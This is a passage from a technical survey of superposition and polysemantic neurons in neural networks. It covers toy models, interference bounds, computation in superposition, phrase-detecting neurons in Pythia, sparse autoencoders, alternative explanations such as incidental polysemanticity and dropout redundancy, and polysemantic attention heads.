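Which features share neurons also depends on which occur together. In toy networks with more structured data, Elhage and colleagues found that features that always appeared together tended to get directions at right angles, or neighbouring directions if there was too little room. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. This helps explain why polysemantic neurons combine unrelated things. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur at the same token, so a neuron that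 responds to both causes little confusion.

### Fractions of a dimension

A feature can share a dimension to different degrees. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure this by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}, \qquad \sum_i C_i \le m$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all others therefore has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network ignores has a capacity of 0 by convention. Each member of an opposite pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Each feature in the triangle has $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$, and the three together use up the plane's two dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total cannot exceed $m$, so once it reaches $m$, more capacity for one feature means less for the others.

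Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity in a different form and called it dimensionality. When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

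The three outcomes can be treated as results of dividing limited capacity among features. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this common amount, and none if even the first increment would reduce it by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity helps more than the last, the best choice is to give some features a full dimension and the others none.

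#### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when returns diminish in a model that has to compute something. The correct output is a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error, with the best constant term, is

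$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (k-1)\sum_i \bigl(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\bigr)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ is the kurtosis, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. The first sum measures how well the network represents each feature's true effect, and the second measures interference. As $k$ grows, the first sum dominates and interference matters relatively less.

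The threshold is $k = 3$, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below it, the network does best to give the $m$ most important features a dimension each and drop the others. Above it, a feature shares if its importance satisfies

$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how scarce dimensions are. More important features get a dimension each and less important ones get nothing.

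Sparsity raises kurtosis. For a feature that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, $k = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$ the kurtosis is 36, and the most important feature that shares neurons can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least important one. The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in trained networks with ReLU and GELU, where common features switched abruptly between being dropped and being fully represented, while rare features shared neurons over a range of importance.

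### The minimum amount of overlap

Clever placement of the directions cannot eliminate interference. If $n$ directions of length 1 lie in $m$ dimensions, with $n$ greater than $m$, the total squared overlap satisfies

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 \ge \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, the matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. This sum is smallest when those $m$ eigenvalues are equal, and is then $n^2/m$. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries gives the bound. The triangle reaches it exactly, because its six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of ¼, which adds up to the 1.5 given by the formula.

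Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If a layer represented ten times as many features (30,720), each feature's squared overlaps with all the others would add up to 9 at the bound. This example assumes that features are 0 or 1 and that positive and negative overlaps balance out. At $p = 0.001$, about 31 features are active at once and the typical error in a reading, before the ReLU, is about 0.1. A constant of $b = -0.5$ would remove almost all false readings and leave true ones near 0.5. At $p = 0.05$, more than 1,500 features are active at once and the typical error is about 0.7, so the same constant would let through false readings for more than a fifth of the absent features.

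These are averages, and some combinations of features are much worse than others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied 0/1 features and proved that the toy model's readout identifies exactly which ones are active, with high probability, for up to about $m/\log n$ active features. This result assumes that features are active at random and their directions are well spread out. For a guarantee that covers every possible combination, the limit falls to about $\sqrt{m}$. In the example, the two limits are roughly 300 and 55, ignoring constant factors. A layer can therefore share neurons heavily and work well on typical text, yet fail on unusual combinations of features.

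### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

The basic toy model does not yet explain polysemantic neurons. Its hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, and any rotation $O$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged:

$$(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$$

The model therefore predicts overlapping directions without predicting which neurons will be mixed, or whether clean and mixed neurons will appear side by side.

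The geometry of the features affects how many of them each neuron has to respond to. If the features form opposite pairs, one can choose axes that each carry only two features. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions overlap in one large block, and each neuron responds to many of them however one rotates the space.

#### A nonlinearity in the hidden layer

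Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer to get real neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron in the best solution was monosemantic when each feature was active at least half the time. When features were active 20 to 50 percent of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each and the other two shared three features. Below about 8 percent, all five neurons were polysemantic.

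This version has a flaw, because the hidden ReLU does nothing useful when the task is only to copy the input. A network that can add constants to its hidden neurons will keep them all positive, where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore chose a task that requires it, computing the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, and the network had separate input and output weights:

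$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b), \qquad \text{target } y_i = |x_i|$$

Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Networks with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. They judged how polysemantic each neuron was by looking at plots of the weights.

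| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | all monosemantic |
| 0.1 | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | a small number highly polysemantic |
| 0.01 | more polysemantic neurons, beside monosemantic ones |
| 0.001 | all highly polysemantic |

In the middle of this range, the monosemantic neurons tended to represent the most important features. Many other neurons had one feature with a large weight and several with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones would come from a mix of features. This resembles the neurons in Gemma 3 4B that looked coherent in their top examples but not across a wider set.

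The networks also learned to control where the interference went. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron with input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 for their absolute values. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. If the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron cancels this error by pushing the second output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero.

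This model links overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons, at least for one simple task. Other causes can mix features even in a wide layer, so a shortage of space may not explain every polysemantic neuron.

### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only has to reconstruct the features it stored, but an MLP layer also has to compute new features from old ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in earlier toy models was largely trivial. Computing an absolute value, for instance, requires only one feature at a time. A harder task is detecting when two features are both present, such as "social" and "security", which together form a phrase with its own meaning.

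For features that are 0 or 1, a single neuron can do this for one pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$$

Detecting every pair among $n$ features this way takes $n(n-1)/2$ neurons, or about 50 million for 10,000 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that shared neurons can do it with far fewer. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. They then check for a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both members. Other features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active at once.

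When the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. The logarithmic factors can be enormous. For the simpler case in which each input feature has its own coordinate, Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor $\log_2^8 n$ alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the requirement grows, but doesn't give a usable size for a real layer.

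#### A limit on computation

Storage alone allows a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit proved a much lower limit for computation. They considered networks that could be set up, by choosing their weights, to compute any given list of ANDs. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold enough information to specify the list. A list of $n'$ outputs takes on the order of $n'\log n'$ bits. A fixed number of $m \times m$ weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of $m^2$ bits. Hence

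$$n' = O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\log m}\right)$$

The limit still applies if the network may get a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half. It also leaves a lot of room for sharing neurons. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights. If it received 10,000 features, there would be about 50 million possible pairs, and specifying one would take about 26 bits. If each weight held one usable bit, the layer could compute at most about 180,000 freely chosen pairs, or 60 per neuron. This limit would rise in proportion to the number of bits per weight. It applies to arbitrary lists of pairs and doesn't estimate what GPT-2 does, but it shows that the number of weights restricts computation even where there is ample room to store the results.

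The construction by Hänni and colleagues seems to break this limit, since it computes about $n^2/2$ outputs with roughly $\sqrt{n}$ neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Detecting all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to record which pairs were chosen, though later layers would still have to pick out the pairs they need. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable. Being able to read a combination from a layer is therefore poor evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

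Adler and Shavit describe a network that computes any chosen list exactly with about $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ neurons, which is close to their limit. In the simplest case, they assign each output a random set of neurons and send both of its input features to that set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its input, so the set is active only if both features are present, apart from noise where sets overlap. The next step averages over each set, and a threshold removes the remaining noise. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the same mechanism in small networks after ordinary training.

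The basic version allows only two active input features at a time. Allowing $v$ of them multiplies the number of neurons required by a factor that includes $v2^v$, which is 10,240 for ten active features. A better construction might avoid this increase. Errors are also a problem in deep networks, because one layer's noise becomes part of the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce noise in the representation, which uses some of the network's depth.

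#### What training finds

Even when neurons can be shared, training may not find a way to share them, or sharing may not help. Shi and colleagues review a dispute that began with a 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues. In that experiment, a network with 50 neurons had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 rare features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, which suggested that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

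*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) returned to the task without the mixing. Shi and colleagues report that a network trained on squared error computed half the features and dropped the others. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. A higher power gives large errors more weight. For example, 50 errors of size 1 give a total loss of 50 in both cases, while 100 errors of size 0.8 give 64 under squared error but only 41 under the fourth power.

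In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another made the network output the second feature in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the shared patterns carry the computation. The absolute-value networks had learned to share neurons under squared error, so that loss does not always prevent sharing. But the result weakens the last step of the argument for layers that compute, because rare features and a shortage of neurons were not enough for training to produce sharing.

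## Whether superposition explains the neurons of trained models

Superposition probably explains many polysemantic neurons in the early layers of language models, where small groups of neurons jointly identify phrases. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the network. A neuron can also become polysemantic because of its random starting weights, because noise during training favors redundancy, or because features don't align with individual neurons. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that no one had measured how much each explanation contributes in trained models.

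### What would count as evidence

A polysemantic neuron alone does not favor any of these explanations. Rotating two perpendicular features makes both neurons polysemantic even though the features do not overlap. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to such changes of basis. Some neurons may only look polysemantic because the inputs that activate them share a word, as Ait Hou and Hwa found.

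Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that studying a single neuron can establish polysemanticity, but that superposition, in the older sense of more features than dimensions, is a claim about a whole layer. Proving it would require identifying more features than the layer has neurons. The table lists what weaker observations leave open.

| Observation | What it leaves open |
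|---|---|
| One neuron responds to unrelated inputs | whether any feature directions overlap |
| Several neurons together identify a feature | whether the feature is a combination of simpler ones |
| Two features overlap and a decoder recovers both | whether the layer was short of neurons |
| A decoder recovers more features than there are neurons | whether later layers use them |

Combinations of simpler features are easy to mistake for superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. No single neuron identifies living female soccer players, but the three together do, even though each has only one meaning. A category can also be divided among neurons, for example if "athlete" has a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues note that this case is easier to recognise, because only one of the neurons is active for any given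 athlete.

### Phrases that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven open language models from the Pythia family for neurons that detect any of 21 two-word phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors". The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. "Social security" reaches the model as two tokens, so some layer has to combine them. For each phrase, the team trained classifiers, each limited to a few neurons, to distinguish text ending in the phrase from text ending in a pair that shared only one of its words, such as "national security".

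Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model detected "prime factors" and also responded to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

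Several such neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that were all active on "social security" and mostly inactive on pairs containing only one of the words. Each neuron also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens.

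To see why the sum works, suppose "social security" activates each of the three neurons at a strength of 2, while an unrelated phrase activates one of them at 4 and the others not at all. A later layer that read only that neuron would treat the unrelated phrase as a strong case of "social security". The sum is 6 for "social security" and 4 for the other phrase, so a threshold of 5 separates them. The method fails only for phrases that activate several of the same neurons.

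Phrases are especially suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model has to avoid reading it as another. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the model has to recover both from a mixed signal, which is much harder. Two phrases of the same length can never cause simultaneous interference. Phrases are also easy to detect, since the two words are either there or not. Detecting whether a text is in French requires accumulating many small clues, so "yes" and "no" are less clearly separated and interference is more likely to cause errors.

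#### How strong the evidence is

The phrase neurons are better evidence for superposition than a list of polysemantic neurons because they show how a model can recover a feature from individually ambiguous neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons detected phrases more accurately than the 50 best directions from random mixtures of all neurons. This counts against rotation as the whole explanation, because neurons would do no better than random directions if the features were at arbitrary angles to them.

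But the team did not count features. They studied 21 phrases, while each layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons. Shi and colleagues add that the three neurons could still represent simpler features that occur together in "social security", although it is hard to imagine simple features that would also explain all the unrelated phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues consider it evident that features outnumber neurons. They argue that GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with about 5 million neurons, probably contains information about more people than that. This makes a shortage of neurons plausible, but a model does not need a separate feature for every person, since thirty independent yes-or-no attributes could distinguish a billion people. The argument is more convincing for phrases such as "social security", whose meaning the model cannot assemble from general attributes of the two words.

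### Weights and depth

Detecting every phrase in a model would take too long, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition in the weights. They worked out how a network could store $n$ features in just two dimensions if only one feature is ever present at a time. The features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. When feature $i$ is present, the reading of feature $j$ before the ReLU is

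$$\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi|i-j|}{n}\right)+b$$

The reading should be 1 for the right feature and no more than 0 for its nearest neighbours on the circle. This requires

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)$$

For five features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.4 and $b$ is about −0.4. For 100 features, they are about 507 and −506. Packing in more features requires larger input weights and a larger negative constant because neighbouring features are closer together, so the network has to magnify the small difference between them and then subtract nearly all of the result.

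In every Pythia model, this combination was much stronger in the early layers than in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect, however. The calculation has one output neuron per feature and concerns features that share residual stream dimensions rather than neurons. The team acknowledges that something other than superposition could have produced the same weights, and that some forms of superposition might not produce them.

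In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, usually a property of a whole passage. Some responded to French text, others to code in the programming language Go or to US patent documents. Setting the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero raised the model's loss on French text by an average of 8 percent and barely changed its loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

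This difference between layers fits the superposition account. In toy models, the most important features get their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons, and recognizing French is important because it helps with every word of a French text. The later finding that transcoders copy few single neurons in the earliest layers of Gemma 3 4B also fits this account. But the French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and Gurnee and colleagues stress that ruling out a rare second meaning is extremely difficult.

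### Loss and the width of the model

If features interfere because they are crowded together, a wider model should make fewer errors. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) calculated how quickly errors should shrink as width grows and compared the prediction with real language models.

They trained toy models much like those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features of differing frequency and far fewer dimensions. To control how many features the model stored, they varied the weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks all weights a little at each step. Strong weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the model stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Reversing the term, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards a length of one, produced strong superposition, in which the model stored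 nearly all the features.

Under weak superposition, the loss came from the dropped features, so its dependence on width varied with how quickly feature frequencies fell off. Under strong superposition, it came from overlaps. The overlaps cannot all be small. Dividing the minimum total squared overlap, $n(n-m)/m$, by the number of ordered pairs of directions shows that the average squared overlap is at least

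$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

When there are many more directions than dimensions, the squared overlap between directions is close to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. The loss depends on these squared overlaps, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship in the toy models for a wide range of feature frequencies, but it broke down when frequencies fell off very steeply.

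Shi and colleagues then fitted the loss of four families of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At that exponent, doubling a model's width lowers the part of the loss that depends on width by about 47 percent, instead of the predicted 50.

The match is little evidence about neurons. For the language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, and not the earlier layers. Tokens in that matrix have to overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 small, for instance, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. It is more informative that the models seem to represent nearly all of the tokens instead of dropping rare ones, and that loss falls with width at about the predicted rate. But other theories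 also predict that loss falls as a power of model size. A stronger test would be to change the amount of interference in a language model without changing its width and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

In the toy experiments, the training settings alone determined whether models with the same data and width stored a few features without overlap or nearly all of them with overlap. The number of features and dimensions is therefore not enough to predict how much a network's features will overlap.

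### What sparse autoencoders add

SAEs often find interpretable directions in layers whose neurons are hard to interpret. This supports the idea that features are directions that need not align with individual neurons. It does not show that features outnumber neurons, because an SAE could also recover two features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with neurons.

The size of a dictionary does not show how many features a model has either. According to Shi and colleagues, the roughly 12 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were the active entries in a dictionary of 34 million. Several entries can be fragments of one feature, and the Gemma Scope team, which built a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that even 30 million entries would not establish 30 million features.

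Good interpretability scores are weak evidence too. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from random starting positions. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This may be partly because an SAE entry is active on only a few inputs. If those inputs have anything in common, a reader can label the entry even if the network doesn't use its direction.

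A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could provide much stronger evidence of superposition if someone showed that its entries are distinct, that a decoder can recover their values, and that changing each one has its own predictable effect on the model. The entries that meet all three conditions would have to outnumber the layer's neurons, so a layer of GPT-2 small would need at least 3,073 of them.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

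In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) propose a different origin, in which a neuron can become polysemantic by accident even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in detail.

A network's weights are random at the start of training, so each neuron happens to be slightly correlated with some features. Training strengthens useful correlations. If something also pushes the network to use few neurons per feature, the neuron that starts with the strongest correlation tends to become the only one representing that feature. Sometimes the same neuron has the strongest initial correlation with two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, and it can end up representing both.

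#### How one neuron wins

The report demonstrates this in a small autoencoder with $n$ features and $m \ge n$ hidden neurons. Only one feature is present in each input. Feature $i$ has a vector $W_i$ of $m$ weights, one for each neuron, and the loss is

$$L=\sum_i\Bigl[(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Bigr]$$

The first term pushes each feature's vector towards a length of one, so that the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second term penalizes interference only between features with a positive overlap. The last term, L1 regularization, penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which favors using few neurons.

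Leaving out interference and some constant factors, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\bigl(|W_{ik}|-\theta\bigr), \qquad \theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

Weights larger than the threshold $\theta$ grow and smaller ones shrink. The threshold rises as the vector's length approaches one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, it is 0.05 when the squared length is 0.8 and 0.2 when the squared length is 0.95, so a weight of 0.1 would grow at first and later shrink to zero. Eventually only one weight remains nonzero, usually the one that was largest at the start.

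#### What happens in a collision

Two features collide when their largest weights belong to the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then sets the false signal for the inactive feature to zero, so the network reproduces both features correctly and training does not push them apart.

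The chance that two given features have their largest weight on the same neuron is $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half the time. With $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Ten features make 45 pairs, and with 20 neurons each pair has a 1 in 40 chance of a lasting collision. On average, about one neuron would become polysemantic, even though ten neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. The next table applies the formula to 256 features.

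| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, wider networks had fewer polysemantic neurons, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. Eliminating these accidental collisions by adding neurons would require a very wide network. With 256 features, having 16 times as many neurons as features still leaves about four collisions, and the expected number falls to one only with 64 times as many.

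Two features that share a neuron in this way are in superposition under the newer definition, which requires overlap and recovery, because their directions are opposite and the ReLU recovers both. The incidental account therefore differs from the usual one in the cause it gives. In the incidental account, the features share a neuron because of the network's initial weights, and the network would perform just as well if they didn't.

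#### Limits of the experiment

The result depends on features never occurring together, because two features in an opposite pair cancel when both are present. A reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect should be measured.

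Once two features share a neuron, occasionally appearing together might not be enough to separate them. Turning one feature's vector slightly towards an unused neuron raises the L1 penalty in proportion to the size of the turn, but a rough calculation suggests that it reduces the error on inputs containing both features only in proportion to the square of the turn. A small enough turn therefore increases the total loss, even if moving the feature completely to the unused neuron would reduce it.

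L1 regularization is also uncommon in modern networks, so in a language model the tendency to use few neurons per feature would have to come from something else, such as the neurons' nonlinearity. The report leaves that possibility for future work. Shi and colleagues report that, in the later paper by Lecomte and colleagues, noise can have the same effect as regularization, so the mechanism does not depend on one penalty.

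Features can also share a neuron harmlessly without having opposite signs. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. The residual stream contains information about which kind of text the model is processing, and later layers can use it to separate the two meanings. Two such features could end up on the same neuron by chance and remain there.

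### Noise and redundancy

A network may also spread features over several neurons to protect them if some neurons fail. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer as a channel that carries information about the input. The densest code uses every neuron for many features, much as in the superposition account, but it has no redundancy, so it is fragile to such failures.

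Dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction $D$ of neurons to zero, causes such failures on purpose. If a feature depends on a single neuron, dropping that neuron deletes the feature. Without redundancy, the information that survives $N$ dropout layers is roughly $(1-D)^N$ of the original capacity, but with error correction it can stay near $1-D$ through all of them. For $D = 0.2$ and five layers, those shares are 33 percent and 80 percent. This protection reduces the number of features the network can carry.

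Marshall and Kirchner tested this on image autoencoders trained with different amounts of dropout. To estimate redundancy, they measured how the variation in a layer's activations is distributed over directions. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the code is redundant. More dropout generally produced more redundancy, especially in the later layers.

The experiment supports the claim about redundancy but not the step from redundancy to polysemantic neurons. Rotating a layer's activations makes its neurons more or less polysemantic without changing this measure. A network could also withstand noise by having three identical neurons for dogs and three for cars, each with one meaning. Spreading features over shared neurons takes fewer neurons than making copies, so noise may well increase polysemanticity when neurons are scarce. On this account, though, noise only adds to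 the effect of the shortage.

### Comparing the explanations

The accounts predict different results if one could change a network while keeping its features fixed.

| Explanation | With more neurons | With a new random start | With other changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | sharing stops once every useful feature has room | different features share | weight decay can change how many features the network stores |
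| Accident of training | sharing declines slowly and continues with many spare neurons | different features share | small disturbances might separate the features |
| Protection against noise | features stay spread out | different neurons share the load | more dropout spreads features further |
| Rotation | no change | a different rotation | a stronger incentive to align features with neurons reduces it |

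In trained language models, the features change with the width. The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. Some features, such as programming languages, depended on fewer neurons in the larger models, but the number of neurons for phrases and parts of speech changed surprisingly little. Extra neurons may not reduce sharing, or their effect may be hidden because larger models also learn more features and sometimes divide a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a larger model might use separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations and in shouting. If the number of features grows with the number of neurons, both the shortage and the accidental account predict continued sharing.

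Retraining a model from a new random start does not distinguish the accounts well either. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models from different training runs and found that few neurons had a close counterpart in the other runs. The starting weights evidently have a large effect on what a neuron ends up doing, as the accidental account requires. But superposition could produce the same result, because when neurons are scarce there are many equally good ways to distribute the features among them, and the starting weights would determine which one the model learns.

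Shi and colleagues describe a more direct test in which Kong and colleagues split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where many features had shared each neuron. The gain in accuracy suggests that sharing was hurting performance, which fits a shortage of neurons better than the idea that sharing is a harmless accident. However, splitting neurons at random worked nearly as well, and adding neurons also reduces accidental sharing.

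Mixture-of-experts models could provide another test, because Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested this prediction directly. The phrase neurons in the experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B fit the prediction, but they come from only one model.

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a procedure that could distinguish between the two main accounts in a trained model. One would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies to preserve the network's behaviour, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. The researchers hoped that each copy would then take over one of the features. If the neuron had shared features by accident, the copies should split them and the loss should barely change. If it had shared them because neurons were scarce, the loss should fall noticeably, and the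 copies might pick up features that the network had dropped. The paper proposes this procedure as a remedy and gives no results.

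## Several roles in one attention head, and one role across several heads

A polysemantic neuron's output is ambiguous, so later layers need other information to determine which of its meanings applies. A polysemantic attention head may avoid this ambiguity because it can write the results of its roles in different directions. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, a possibility that *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* had also raised. The share of polysemantic heads in a model, such as the 90 percent estimate for GPT-2 small, therefore doesn't measure the amount of superposition in its attention layers.

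### Separate directions for separate roles

A neuron always writes along the same direction, while a head in GPT-2 small can write along up to 64 independent directions. Suppose a unit with a two-dimensional output responds to both dates and web addresses. If it is a neuron with the output vector (1, 1), it writes (1, 1) for both at an activation of 1, and every later layer that reads this output gets the same number for both. A head can write (1, 0) when it attends to a date and (0, 1) when it attends to an address. A later layer that reads the first coordinate then gets 1 for a date and 0 for an address, without information from any other head.

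The head is still limited because its attention weights at each token sum to one, so two roles triggered at the same token have to share them. The table shows the output for different attention scores, which are the inputs to the softmax. The head can also attend to the first token of the text, which has a score of 0 and contributes nothing to the output.

| Score of the date | Score of the address | Output |
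|---|---|---|
| 4 | no address | (0.98, 0) |
| no date | 4 | (0, 0.98) |
| 4 | 4 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 4 | 6 | (0.12, 0.88) |

When the scores are equal, each role produces about half its usual output, so a later layer that ignored readings below 0.6 would miss both. When the address has a score of 6, the date's signal almost disappears. The two roles weaken each other's signals, but neither signal looks like the other. Neurons in superposition, by contrast, can produce false readings of absent features.

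Some heads may use this competition. A head can attend to A when it is present, and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads do this, because they have so far studied attention between one pair of tokens at a time.

Sharing a head also saves parameters. The four weight matrices of one head in GPT-2 small contain 196,608 numbers, as many as the input and output weights of 128 neurons. Giving every minor behaviour its own head would use that many parameters for each one, only to avoid occasional competition between behaviours.

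A head's roles don't necessarily use separate directions, even with 64 available. If two roles write along overlapping directions, later layers may need the output of other heads to distinguish them, and the head is then both polysemantic and in superposition.

The contrast with neurons also needs some qualification, because neurons can disambiguate each other's meanings without superposition. Two neurons that hold a rotated pair of features do this, even though the features do not overlap. Luger and colleagues, however, say that a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to disambiguate its meanings, and that this is superposition by definition. The disambiguating information can also come from outside the MLP layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished the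 three cases, but the residual stream did, and the model made sensible predictions for each.

### Heads with several distinct roles

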